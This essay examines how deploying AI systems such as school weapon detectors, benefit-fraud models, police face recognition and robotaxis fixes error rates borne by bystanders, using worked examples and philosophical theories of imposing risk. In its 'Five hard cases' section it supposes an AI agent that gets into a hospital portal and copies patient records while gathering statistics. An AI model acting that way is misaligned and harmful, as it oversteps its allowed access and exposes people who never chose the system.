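# Who Sets the Acceptable Error Rate When AI Harms People Who Did Not Choose It

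## How deploying a system fixes an error rate

Organisations use AI systems to check faces against police watchlists, pick out suspicious benefit claims, remove posts from online platforms and drive cars. These systems all make mistakes, and many of them affect people who had no say in whether the systems were used. In October 2025, for example, a 16-year-old named Taki Allen had just eaten a bag of crisps outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, when several police officers pulled up, pointed guns at him and handcuffed him. Software that searches the school's camera images for weapons had flagged the bag as a gun. According to The Baltimore Banner, spokespeople for the school district and for Omnilert, the company behind the software, said the technology was working as intended.

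An engineer can tune a gun detector so that it almost never mistakes a crisp packet for a gun, but the same adjustment makes it miss more guns. Anyone who installs a detector therefore in effect accepts some number of false alarms in exchange for the guns it finds, whether or not anyone wrote that number down.

Two organisations usually help set the error rate. The developer (called the provider in EU law) builds the system, and the deployer, such as a police force, a benefits agency or a platform, uses it. The person harmed by an error is often neither a customer nor an employee of either. Such a person is a bystander, someone who is exposed to a system's errors but did not choose to use it and cannot practically avoid it.

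### Scores and thresholds

Most of these systems produce a score, then use it to make a decision. A fraud model uses what an agency knows about a claim to estimate the probability that the claim is fraudulent. A face recognition system scores how alike the faces in two photographs are. If the score is above a certain level, called the threshold, the system acts, for example by alerting an officer. The FedID community's *Biometric Face Recognition* (2020), a guide that American identity specialists wrote for policymakers, describes the threshold as a setting that the user adjusts to make a system more or less strict.

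A system with a threshold can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is a case that the system flags but should not, such as an honest claimant whom the agency then investigates. A false negative is a case that the system should flag but does not, such as a fraudulent claim that goes through.

Moving the threshold trades one error for the other because the scores of honest people and fraudsters overlap. Many honest people have untidy records (two jobs, a recent move, a shared address), and a careful fraudster may have a tidy one, so no threshold separates all the fraudsters from everyone else. Lowering it flags more fraudsters but also more honest people, while raising it flags fewer of both.

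Better technology can reduce both kinds of error at once. The US National Academies' review *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) shows one developer's error rates roughly halving each year from 2017. But a police force benefits only if it buys the newer algorithm, and it then still has to set a threshold for what counts as a match.

### A worked example

To see the size of the trade-off, suppose a benefits agency receives 100,000 claims, one per person, and 1% are fraudulent. That 1% is the base rate, the share of all cases that the system is meant to detect. The agency therefore has 1,000 fraudulent claimants and 99,000 honest ones. It can set a loose threshold for its model, which catches 80% of the fraudulent claimants and flags 2% of the honest ones, or a strict threshold, which catches 60% of the fraudulent claimants and flags 0.5% of the honest ones.

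| | Loose | Strict | Loose minus strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 800 | 600 | 200 |
| Frauds missed | 200 | 400 | −200 |
| Honest claimants flagged | 1,980 | 495 | 1,485 |
| All claimants flagged | 2,780 | 1,095 | 1,685 |
| Honest share of those flagged | 71% | 45% | 26 points |

The model wrongly flags only 2% of honest people, but 71% of the people on its list are honest because the base rate of fraud is so low. There are 99 honest claimants for every fraudster, so 2% of the honest is a bigger number than 80% of the fraudulent. If only 0.1% of claims were fraudulent, the same loose setting would flag 80 frauds and 1,998 honest people, and 96% of the list would be honest. If 10% were fraudulent, honest people would make up just 18% of it. The model's two error rates are the same in all three cases. So an agency that builds a model for one group of claimants and then runs it on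 another, such as all claimants instead of only those staff already suspected, can change the share of flagged people who are honest without changing the threshold.

Moving from the strict setting to the loose one catches 200 more frauds and flags 1,485 more honest people, or about 7.4 honest people for each extra fraud. An official who picks the loose setting has in effect decided that catching one more fraud is worth putting at least 7.4 honest people under suspicion, and one who picks the strict setting has decided that it isn't. Neither may have thought about it in those terms, but choosing a setting, or leaving it unchanged, also means choosing an exchange rate between frauds caught and honest people flagged.

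### The cost rule

Decision theory has a standard rule for where to put the threshold. Write p for the probability that a claim is fraudulent, C_FP for the cost of flagging an honest claimant and C_FN for the cost of missing a fraud, and count correct decisions as costing nothing. Flagging the claim is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Leaving the claim alone is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Flagging is the cheaper option when the first of these amounts is smaller, which rearranges to:

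p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, worked out the general version for machine learning, and Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, give this simpler one. The threshold depends only on how many times worse one error is than the other. If missing a fraud is nine times as bad as flagging an honest person, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. In the benefits example, an exchange rate of 7.4 corresponds to a threshold of about 12%. The table gives the same figure, since 200 of the 1,685 extra people whom the loose setting flags are fraudsters. Whether the agency should investigate these extra people depends on whether a 12% chance of fraud is enough to justify an investigation.

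The formula can also be used backwards, to work out from a threshold somebody has already chosen how much worse one kind of error is treated than the other. This is commonly done when evaluating medical tests. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) explains that a threshold of 0.1 treats getting the positive cases right as nine times as important as getting the negative ones right. Some real thresholds are far lower. In *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) mention an American guideline under which doctors consider preventive medication when a patient's predicted chance of invasive breast cancer within five years is above 1.66%. By the formula, that threshold treats a missed case as about 59 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, and many patients might well agree.

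A lot of software uses a threshold of 50%. Ling and Sheng describe this as the fixed default of traditional methods, and it is right only if both errors are equally bad. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, also treats the two errors as equally bad. In the benefits example, the strict setting is 99.1% accurate and the loose one 97.8%. A system that never flagged anyone would be 99% accurate, so it would beat the loose setting while catching no fraud. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that accuracy was the most common measure for yes-or-no systems at two of them. They object that judging a criminal sentencing tool by accuracy treats wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equal harms, which most legal and ethical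 traditions do not.

The formula requires p to be a believable probability. If a model ranks cases well but its probabilities are off, a developer can still find a good threshold by trying several on past cases, as Ling and Sheng point out. Dominitz and Manski show that when a model rests on wrong assumptions, a threshold that would suit a correct model may perform badly. Face recognition scores are not probabilities. The National Academies warn that every developer uses its own scale, some running from 0 to 1 and others from 0 to 19,000, so a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that two photographs show the same person. A police force can still measure both errors at several settings and compare them, as in the table, but it can't get its threshold directly from the formula.

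### Whose costs count

Setting the two costs is harder, because somebody has to decide what counts as a cost and to whom. Elkan gives the example of a bank that approves or refuses credit card payments. The bank loses the whole amount if it approves a fraudulent payment, because it is liable for it, and $20 if it refuses a legitimate one, because that annoys the customer. These figures are sensible for a bank, but they leave out the effect on the customer, who may have been trying to buy a train ticket home. The user guide for scikit-learn, a popular machine learning library, similarly describes picking the cut-off that minimises a "business cost".

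We can add made-up prices to the benefits agency example. A missed fraud costs the agency £3,000, and investigating an honest claimant takes £150 of staff time. The ratio is 20 to 1, well above 7.4, so the loose threshold is cheaper. But if the agency stops payments while it investigates, six weeks without money might do £600 worth of harm to an honest claimant through late rent and borrowing. Including that harm raises the cost of a false positive to £750 and lowers the ratio to 4 to 1, which makes the strict threshold cheaper. The result changes only because the agency now counts a cost that honest claimants were already bearing, since the model and the claimants are the same.

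The £600 is debatable. Some people would set it much higher, and others would deny that a wrongful accusation has a price at all, an objection the formula cannot account for. One reasonable response is to publish results for a range of cost ratios. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a study of when donated kidneys should be allocated outside the usual waiting-list order, fixes seven ratios in advance, from 0.1 to 9. The threshold falls from 91% to 10% over that range, so readers can see how much of the answer depends on values and how much on the model.

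### What to divide by

Anyone who reports an error rate has to choose a total to divide by. The loose threshold flags 1,980 honest people, which is 2% of honest claimants, 71% of the people flagged, and about 2.5 honest people for every fraud caught. All three figures are correct, but they are useful to different people. Someone considering applying for benefits wants to know the 2%. An investigator reviewing a flagged file needs the 71%, because it means the claimant has probably done nothing wrong.

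How often the system runs also affects whom it flags. Suppose the agency scores every claim monthly instead of once, and each time wrongly flags 2% of honest claimants. If each month's errors were independent, the system would flag about 22% of honest claimants at least once within a year. In practice the errors probably wouldn't be independent, since a person whose record looks odd in January is likely to look odd in February. The system would then flag fewer people, but it would flag the same ones repeatedly. The monthly error rate would be 2% in both cases.

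The choice of total changes the error rate most when cameras scan crowds. The Western Australian Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* reports nine incorrect alerts in a 2026 trial as 0.00065% of the faces scanned, but the same nine were 3.1% of the alerts. Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, prefers to measure errors as a share of alerts. In its example, cameras with a false positive rate of 0.1% scan 100,000 innocent people and produce 100 false alarms. If the crowd also contains one real suspect, about 99% of the alerts are wrong. The arithmetic is correct, but the assumed false positive rate is roughly 150 times the one in the trial. Neither calculation includes the wanted people the cameras missed, and according to the FedID guide, one error rate without the other gives no insight into how well an algorithm performs.

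### Setting a threshold and releasing a system

In facial recognition, fraud detection and content moderation, the deployer usually sets the error rate by adjusting a threshold. Automated driving is different. A driverless car's software does contain thresholds, such as how confident it must be that a shape is a pedestrian before it brakes, and braking too readily can cause rear-end collisions. But no threshold directly sets the number of injuries per million miles. The developer builds the whole system and estimates how often it will hurt someone, and then somebody decides whether that rate is low enough to put the cars on public roads. The decision to release the system fixes an error rate, as setting a threshold does. If a fleet drives 50 million miles and injures one person per million miles, whoever released it accepted about 50 injuries to people who could not be identified beforehand.

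A benefits agency can count false alarms and missed fraud on old claims, provided that someone has established which claims were fraudulent, and it can change the threshold the next day. Releasing driverless cars is closer to a yes-or-no decision, although a developer can restrict them to certain streets or weather. That decision also depends on estimating the rate of a rare event. By a common statistical rule of thumb, one million miles without an injury is still consistent with a true rate of up to about three injuries per million miles. The alternative to releasing the cars is more driving by humans, which is why arguments about driverless cars focus so heavily on how their crash rates compare with people's.

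### Where someone can fix the rate

Several people may set a system's error rate at different points, and they don't always know about each other. The developer acts first, by choosing a default. The National Academies note that the owner of a face recognition system sets its threshold, often on the provider's recommendation. A deployer that accepts the recommendation without testing it also accepts the developer's view of which errors matter.

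At the procurement stage, a contract can prevent the buyer from changing most of the system. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studies the kind of software that colleges buy to predict which students will drop out. Vendors generally forbid the college to change the model, so the college can do little except adjust its output, for example by changing thresholds. The researchers tested six such adjustments on 168,550 student records from an Ontario college, under simulated contract limits. The adjustments moved errors from one group of students to another without consistently reducing the disparities. This was a simulation using one college's data, but the problem also arises outside education. The Regulatory Review's *Procuring the Algorithmic State With Better Policy Analysis* summarises an argument by the scholars Mulligan and Bamberger about a criminal sentencing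 tool, where evidence suggested that the state had let the software vendor decide how to account for gender.

The deployer's policy then determines what happens after a flag. At Kenwood, the district's security staff had already reviewed and cancelled the alert, but the principal did not know this and contacted the school's police officer. Charles County's schools installed the same product in the same year and send its alerts only to their security team. Their safety director told The Baltimore Banner that they had had no false positives, but also described calling parents about toy weapons, so the director probably meant that no false alarm had led to police involvement. A policy only helps if people follow it. In Kentucky, Alain Vizcay Osorio is suing a detective who allegedly had him arrested for cheque fraud on the basis of a face match alone, although department policy allowed matches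 only as leads. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. Deployers can also change the threshold. British police chiefs raised one in 2024 to reduce bias and reversed the change a month later, according to Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*.

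Staffing can set the error rate without anyone discussing errors. If the benefits agency has enough investigators for 1,095 files, it will run the strict setting, and if it gets money to investigate 1,685 more, it can run the loose one. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) analyses planners with limited capacity, and in one of its cases the best threshold is the one that flags just enough people to fill the available places. This makes sense for reminder calls, where an unnecessary call does little harm. For fraud investigations, it would mean that the staffing budget determines how many honest people come under suspicion. Hiring too few reviewers causes a different problem, because reviewers under time pressure will make mistakes, as the National Academies observe of face recognition.

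Some systems also need a regulator's approval before anyone may use them. A regulator that approves a system based on test results accepts the error rate in those results, even if the approval contains no number. After that, whoever has the authority to switch the system off continues to accept its error rate for as long as they leave it on. The Western Australian Police Force lists the ability to stop a deployment among its safeguards, but does not say how many incorrect alerts would require officers to stop one.

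## Who counts as a bystander, and when a risk may be imposed without consent

The person who decides whether to leave a system switched on is rarely the person its errors harm. Whether someone is a bystander depends on the system. A woman who rides to work in a robotaxi is its passenger, but she is a bystander to another robotaxi when she gets out and crosses the road in front of it.

Bystanders are easy to confuse with users, customers and data subjects. A user, such as the robotaxi passenger or the investigator who opens a fraud model's list, operates a system or asks it for something. A customer pays for the system and is often an organisation, such as the benefits agency that bought the model. In European data protection law, a data subject is an identifiable person whose personal data an organisation processes. A benefit claimant is both a data subject and a bystander, but a cyclist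 hit by a car whose sensors never detected her may have no data in the system, so rights to see and correct her data would not help her much.

### Five hard cases

In less obvious cases, it helps to ask whether the person knew about the system, whether they could refuse it, and whether they benefit from it. Whether they could refuse matters most for deciding who is a bystander, and that depends on how hard it would be to refuse. In *Dominating Risk Impositions*, the philosophers Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) give the example of a swimmer who relies on a coach not to push her too hard. If she can easily find another coach, she isn't at this one's mercy.

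| Person | Knew? | Could refuse? | Benefits? | Bystander? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian near a robotaxi | Often | Only by avoiding the streets | Perhaps | Yes |
| Claimant who applied for a benefit but not to be scored | Rarely | Only by going without the benefit | Slightly | Yes |
| Poster who accepted a platform's terms | Roughly | Usually, by leaving | Yes | Usually not |
| Person attacked in a post that the filter left up | Sometimes | No | Yes, from the posts it removes | Yes |
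| Patient whose records someone else's AI agent exposes | No | No | No | Yes |

A pedestrian can know about a risk without agreeing to it. In December 2018 residents of Chandler, Arizona, threw rocks at self-driving cars being tested there and slashed their tyres. One of the cars had nearly hit the ten-year-old son of a couple named O'Polka, and his mother complained that nobody had asked them whether they wanted to be part of a "beta test". The residents knew about the cars but could avoid them only by staying off their own streets.

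The benefit claimant is a harder case because they chose to apply. Applying for public money can reasonably be taken as agreeing to checks in general, but the claimant had no say in this check or its threshold, and refusing it means going without rent money. If the agency offered a slower review by staff, with no penalty for choosing it, claimants who stayed with the model would no longer be bystanders.

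People who post on a platform have usually clicked to accept terms that mention moderation, and moderation makes the platform more pleasant for them. Someone who posts holiday photographs can leave if the filter annoys them. A baker who accepted the same terms but takes all her orders through the platform may lose her business if she leaves, or if the filter wrongly removes her page, so her position is much closer to the claimant's. How much people would lose by leaving varies by degree, so some will always be on the border of the definition.

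When the filter misses a post that attacks someone (a false negative), the person harmed may never have had an account. Maheshwari and Nyholm define imposing a risk as creating or raising the likelihood of something bad happening to someone else. By that definition the filter doesn't impose a risk on her. It lowers her risk, since there would be more such posts without it. Her complaint is against the platform, which raises her risk by carrying the post to a million readers, and against a manager who raises it by making the filter more lenient.

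The patient is the clearest case of a bystander. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to gather public health statistics, and the agent gets into a hospital's portal and copies patient records. The patient may use the portal and is certainly one of the hospital's data subjects, but she has no relationship with the company or its agent. She could not have refused a system she had never heard of. The hospital did not choose the agent either, so choosing her hospital carefully would not have given her any control over it.

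### Voluntary and involuntary risk

People seem to treat risks they choose differently from risks others impose on them. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to measure the difference by comparing the death rates of various activities with their economic benefits. He inferred that people accept voluntary risks, such as skiing, about a thousand times greater than involuntary ones that bring the same benefit. In *Revealed Preferences*, a comment on Starr's work, Otway and Cohen (1975) describe society's preferences about risk as an important input into decisions on large-scale technologies. If skiers accepted a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000, for instance, Starr's ratio would suggest a limit of 1 in 10 million for an involuntary risk with similar benefits.

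Starr's method assumes that people accept the risks they currently live with. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Fischhoff and colleagues instead asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and say how much risk would be acceptable. The participants generally thought current risks were too high, and saw little systematic relationship between an activity's risks and its benefits. If they were right, existing death rates show what people put up with, which may be far more than they would agree to.

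Seventy-six members of one organisation don't represent the public, and people can easily ask for less risk when a questionnaire doesn't say what safety would cost. But there is a simpler reason to distrust Starr's method for bystanders, which is that behaviour reveals a preference only if the person had an alternative. A claimant who keeps claiming after the agency installs a fraud model shows that she needs the money, not that she accepts the model's errors. Voluntary activities also tend to be familiar and partly under people's control, so the ratio between the risks people accept from skiing and from electric power reflects more than the effect of choice. Even a perfect measurement of what people tolerate would not settle what risks others may impose on them.

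### Why consent can't be the whole answer

If nobody could impose a risk on others without their consent, even ordinary activities would be forbidden, which philosophers call the problem of paralysis. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, observes that there is always a small chance that a car's brakes will fail on the way to work, or that an electrical appliance will short-circuit and start a fire. No driver can ask permission of everyone along the route. If consent were required, a single resident could veto robotaxis for a whole city, as well as the human drivers they were meant to replace. Deciding by vote would remove the individual veto, but the people who were outvoted would not have consented.

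The opposite rule, that consent never matters, would let a government ruin a few people whenever enough others gained a little. Most philosophers who write about risk look for a rule between these two, and an invented case helps to compare their proposals.

Suppose a country of 50 million people runs an automated fraud check on every bank account. The check saves each person £5 a year by reducing fraud. Each year it also wrongly flags one person in a million as a criminal and freezes their money for so long that they lose their home. Nobody can opt out. Assume £400,000 would fully compensate each victim. In the first version, everyone runs the same risk. In the second, all the victims come from a group of 500,000 people whose names vary in spelling between databases, perhaps because clerks copied them from another alphabet.

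| | First version: everyone | Second version: the group | Second version: everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50 million | 500,000 | 49.5 million |
| Expected victims per year | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Each person's yearly risk | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | None |
| Each person's benefit | £5 | £5 | £5 |
| Each person's expected loss | £0.40 | £40 | £0 |
| Expected gain or loss overall | £4.60 gain | £35 loss | £5 gain |

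### Adding up the benefits

One answer is that a risk may be imposed when doing so produces the greatest total benefit. This assumes that all good and bad effects on people can be measured on a common scale, that an uncertain effect counts in proportion to its probability, and that a gain or loss counts equally whoever receives it. Professional risk analysts work in a similar way. They often use "risk" to mean the probability of an unwanted event multiplied by a measure of how bad it is, as the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson explains in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004).

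The fraud check produces £250 million of benefits and £20 million of harm a year, so it passes. It passes by the same margin in the second version, because the calculation doesn't depend on who the victims are. It would keep passing until 625 people a year were losing their homes.

The main objection to adding up benefits across people is that nobody receives the total. Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018) quotes C. S. Lewis's point that when two people in a room both have toothache, no one is suffering twice as much, even though one can say there is twice as much pain in the room. Likewise, when 50 million people each gain £5, none of them gains anything remotely comparable to what a victim loses.

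A defender can fairly reply that a lost home should count for more than £400,000, because money matters more to someone who is losing a home than to someone who is £5 better off. That would lower the number of victims the calculation allows, but even if each lost home counted as £4 million, the system would still pass with 62 victims a year.

The defender's better reply is that ignoring numbers can be just as bad. Endörfer discusses the philosopher Aaron James's example of the rule that lets ambulances break traffic laws. If speeding ambulances kill one person and save two, it seems wrong to treat the second life saved as making no difference. The objection to adding up gains is therefore strongest where the gains are trivial, as with the fraud check, and much weaker for driverless cars, where either choice may lead to deaths.

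### Paying the victims

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) starts from individual rights, which others may not infringe without permission, rather than from total harms and benefits. Forbidding every act that might infringe these rights would rule out too much, and it is usually impossible to get permission in advance from everyone who might be hurt. So some risky acts may go ahead, provided that whoever acts compensates the people they harm enough to leave them no worse off than if the act had never taken place.

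Fully compensating 50 victims of the fraud check would cost £20 million, or 40p per person, and leave everyone with £4.60 of their £5. The cost is the same in both versions. As long as the money repairs the loss, even a victim in the second version is no worse off than they would have been without the fraud check.

Money often can't repair the loss, most obviously when somebody dies. Nozick adds that people may fear a harm even when they are sure they will be compensated. He also points out that full compensation only returns victims to where they started, so whoever imposed the risk keeps the entire gain, whereas in a negotiation the victims could have asked for a share. He treats these as reasons to prohibit some acts outright, which limits how far compensation can replace consent. Endörfer makes a similar point with the example of someone who aims a mostly loaded revolver at a stranger's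 legs and pulls the trigger once, which hardly anyone would think acceptable even if the shooter offered to pay for any damage.

A supporter of compensation can answer that the fraud check is very different from the revolver. A risk of one in a million frightens few people, and the operator could pay victims more than full compensation so that they share in the gain. This answer works reasonably well for the first version. In the second, people with inconsistent records would know that the risk fell on them, and at one in 10,000 a year they would have some reason to worry.

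In practice, victims get paid only if they find out that the software made a mistake and can prove it. If half of them failed to do both, the operator's compensation bill would drop to £10 million, and the system would look cheaper because it had left more victims uncompensated.

### Exchanging risks fairly

Hansson holds that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but he allows exceptions. As Maheshwari and Nyholm summarise his view, exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if and only if it belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers, for example, expose one another to a small risk, and in return each gets to drive.

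The argument is attractive for bystanders because it requires that the person at risk gain, as well as society. In the first version of the fraud check, everyone gains and the risks are equal. In the second version, half a million people carry the whole risk and lose £35 a year each on average, so the exchange fails this requirement even though the total benefit is the same.

Much depends on how broadly one defines the system. A minister might say that people with inconsistent records also get vaccines, roads and policing, and so benefit overall. A broad enough definition would justify imposing almost any risk. Hansson's supporters could insist that the benefits come from the same practice as the risks, or at least that people bear similar risks for one another's sake. That would block the minister's argument, but it would also make many AI systems harder to justify. Drivers endanger each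 other, but pedestrians don't impose comparable risks on a robotaxi company, nor do claimants on an agency that uses a fraud model. In those cases the person at risk has to benefit in some other way, such as through safer streets or quicker payments, and the operator would have to show that they do.

### Justifying the risk to each person

Contractualism, a moral theory developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, generalizes the demand for a personal advantage. It holds that a practice is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object only on their own behalf, so small complaints from many people do not add up to a large one. Rejecting a principle because it burdens you is unreasonable if every alternative would burden someone else much more. Endörfer gives the example of Bob, whose death would spare ten million people slight discomfort. Killing him is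 wrong, however many people are uncomfortable, because he would lose his life and no one else has a complaint nearly as strong.

Contractualists disagree about how the test should work when nobody knows who will be harmed. Ex ante contractualists compare people's complaints before the outcome, when each person faces only a small risk, while ex post contractualists compare them afterward, when somebody has suffered the harm in full.

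Johann Frick defended the ex ante view in 2015 with an example that Rüger sets out. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine is certain to save them all but will paralyse one leg in each child. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of complete recovery and a 0.1% chance of death, so about a thousand will die. Frick asks us to think about a single child. Rüger scores full health as 10, life with a paralysed leg as 8 and death as 0. The second vaccine then has an expected value of 9.99 for each child, compared with 8 for the first, so anyone who cared only about one particular child would choose the second. Afterwards, one could tell even the parents of a child who died that the choice had been in that child's best interest, given what anyone knew at the time.

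A third vaccine also saves 999,000 children, but everyone knows in advance which thousand it will fail. No one could tell those thousand children that using it was in their interest, so Frick would rather use the vaccine that paralyses.

By this reasoning, the first version of the fraud check is acceptable because everyone can expect to be £4.60 better off. The second version is unacceptable because members of the group can expect to lose £35 each, while no one else would lose more than £5 by giving up the system.

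James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, warns that if only prospects count, it becomes unclear how contractualism differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The two methods give the same result for the first version of the fraud check. Each person's prospects stay positive until the risk reaches 1 in 80,000, which is 625 victims in a country of 50 million, the same limit as before. The results differ only when some people have worse prospects than others.

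Rüger also objects that, on Frick's view, what you should do can change when only your knowledge changes. Suppose a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, 25 of them made of extra-heavy glass, and makes you choose whether he shoots at the ordinary box or at the other 25. If he shoots at the ordinary box, the person inside dies. If he shoots at the others, flying glass permanently disfigures the 25 people inside, leaving each at 9.5 on a scale where full health is 10. If you can see that a woman named Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists agree that you should save her. But if the boxes are opaque, each hostage has, as far as you know, a 1 in 26 chance of being in the ordinary box. Each then has an expected value of 9.62 if the villain shoots at that box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. On Frick's view, you should now let one hostage die to spare the other 25 a fairly minor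 injury, because you don't know who is in the ordinary box.

Frick would reply that the numbers have changed each hostage's own prospects, so nobody is adding up different people's complaints. This is consistent, but it makes the justification depend heavily on what the decision-maker knows. That is a serious weakness with AI systems, because their errors often fall on particular people because of something in their records. In the second version of the fraud check, the victims come from a definite group, but the operator will believe that everyone runs the same risk until somebody compares the victims' files. Until then, the system would seem justified to all 50 million people on the ex ante view, which would give the operator a reason not to compare the files.

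Frick has a partial answer. He allows doctors to skip an expensive test that could identify the children whom a vaccine will fail, given justifiable limits on what they should spend to find out. Comparing 50 files takes little effort, so an operator that hadn't done it could not use its ignorance as an excuse. This may be the most useful practical lesson of the ex ante view.

Frick's theory also has trouble with large numbers. He compares rescuing one trapped miner with spending the same money to cut the risk of death for 100 others from 3% to 1%, which would save two lives on average. His theory favours the trapped miner, whose complaint is the strongest. It would still favour him if there were 1,000 others, even though reducing their risk would save 20 lives on average. Frick concedes that this goes too far and that contractualism must be supplemented with other principles. Rüger points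 out that a defender of the ex post view could supplement it in the same way.

On the ex post view, the fraud check fails in both versions, because somebody will almost certainly lose a home, and that person's complaint is far stronger than anyone's complaint about losing £5. Critics say this view would prohibit far too much, apparently including air travel, because sooner or later a piece of an aircraft will fall on someone who never flies.

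Endörfer defends the ex post view by appealing to compensation. If people who lose their homes are fully compensated, they no longer have the strongest complaint, and the fraud check may go ahead. Where money can't repair the harm, a risky practice can still be acceptable if it prevents a greater number of equally serious harms, as speeding ambulances do. Otherwise, Endörfer accepts that we may have to give up some practices, such as flying planes over houses. On this view, if victims of the fraud check sometimes killed themselves, the £5 savings could not justify it, however small the risk to each person, unless it also prevented comparable harms.

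Endörfer limits the view to foreseeable harms so that people cannot veto conduct over every remote risk. A harm counts as foreseeable when each of n people has about a 1 in n chance of suffering it, which Endörfer also describes as a probability close to one that somebody will. The two descriptions do not quite match, because a 1 in n risk to each person gives only about a 63% chance of at least one victim. The fraud check, with 50 expected victims, is well past either limit. If 500 towns of 100,000 people each bought their own version, however, each town would have roughly a 10% chance of a victim in any year and could call the harm unforeseeable, even though there would still be about 50 victims a year nationwide. Endörfer's definition concerns permission for a type of conduct, so all the towns can be judged together, but someone still has to decide which systems count as the same type.

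The ex post view is better on when to pay compensation. Endörfer imagines Jeb, an Amish farmer who loses an arm to falling aircraft debris. Ten million people who never fly live under the flight paths, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of such an injury. Every victim could be paid $500,000 afterwards, or everyone at risk could be paid 50 cents beforehand, with nothing more for the victims. The expected value is the same, so anyone who considers only people's prospects beforehand has no reason to prefer paying the victims. If the advance payment rose to a dollar, they would have to prefer paying in advance. Endörfer calls this callous, and it is hard to disagree. It would mean giving everyone in the country 40p and then telling 50 people who had lost their homes that they had already been compensated.

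Defenders of the ex ante view reply that most people are cautious and would choose the large payment to victims. Endörfer answers that a big enough payment in advance would win over cautious people too. That is true, but the operator would need a bigger budget. With £20 million, it can give everyone 40p or give each victim £400,000, and people who insure their houses would presumably choose the second. So the ex ante view can often support paying the victims, but it can't explain why they would be entitled to the money if everyone had preferred a slightly larger sum up front. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen tries to combine the two views by counting both the harm that people suffer and the risk they live under. For people with inconsistent records, a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of losing their home would then be a burden even if they never lost it.

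### Power over other people's safety

Even with fair prospects and generous compensation, a fraud check could still be something one organisation imposes on 50 million people without asking them. Maheshwari and Nyholm think this can be wrong in itself. They draw on republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy which holds that people are unfree when somebody else can interfere with their choices at will and with impunity. A slave whose master is kind and never interferes is still unfree in this sense. On this view, someone with unchecked power to decide what risks other people face has that kind of power over them, because it determines which of their options are safe. Using it therefore wrongs them, whether or not anyone gets hurt.

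Maheshwari and Nyholm apply this to Arizona. Companies had moved their trials there from states with stricter rules, such as California, and nothing obliged the companies or the state to consult residents. On this account, the O'Polkas have a complaint even though their son was unharmed, because they were relying on a company's goodwill for the safety of their street.

The domination account may condemn too much. Someone who throws a frisbee in a park puts strangers at slight risk without asking, and so does every driver. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that such activities may involve some domination, which counts against them, but that their benefits often outweigh it. This is plausible, but it is in tension with their claim elsewhere in the paper that a dominating risk is likely to be impermissible whatever its benefits. If benefits can outweigh domination, deciding when they do requires one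 of the other theories.

They also consider the objection that the real problem is sometimes an existing relationship, such as an employer's power over staff, and that the risk is only a symptom. They answer that domination comes in degrees and can spread into new parts of life. A benefits agency already had power over claimants before it bought any software, because it could refuse their claims, but it gains further power if it can also put any claimant under suspicion by changing a threshold that claimants cannot see.

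Judging the fraud check by this approach means asking whether the operator can change the threshold without explaining itself to anyone, whether a person with a frozen account can reach somebody who can unfreeze it, and whether the operator loses anything when it makes mistakes. The table of gains and losses leaves these things out. If the answers are bad enough, the operator dominates all 50 million people, including those whose accounts it never touches. The second version is worse, because people with inconsistent records make up only 1% of the population and the other 99% stand to lose £5 a year by helping them.

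Maheshwari and Nyholm suggest giving people at risk a part in the decision, and ways to challenge it and hold those responsible to account. They doubt that money is enough, since people can remain just as dependent after receiving it. An independent appeals body that could unfreeze an account within a day would reduce the operator's power and save most of the homes, while a cheque for £400,000 two years later would leave the operator free to do it again.

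## What "acceptable" means in risk regulation and law

Maheshwari and Nyholm would give the people at risk a part in the decision, but law and regulation usually leave it to a regulator, a court or, quite often, the organisation that creates the risk. The tests they apply also vary in strictness, so a risk can pass one and fail another.

### A limit on the risk of death

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates risks arising from work, has tried to put numbers on acceptability. It first published its tolerability framework in 1988 and says the principles have not changed since. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) gives the fullest account.

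HSE sorts risks into three regions. Those in the top region are unacceptable whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity. Those in the bottom region are "broadly acceptable", meaning comparable to risks that people treat as trivial in daily life. Those in the middle region are "tolerable", meaning that people put up with them for some benefit, on the understanding that somebody assesses them properly, keeps them as low as reasonably practicable and reviews them from time to time.

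When the public is exposed to a risk for the sake of society as a whole, HSE puts the upper boundary at a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year. For workers it is 1 in 1,000. The lower boundary is 1 in a million for both groups. HSE calls these figures guidelines and warns against using them as rigid benchmarks. They also cover only deaths, so they offer no guidance on how often software may cause people to lose their homes or be handcuffed by mistake.

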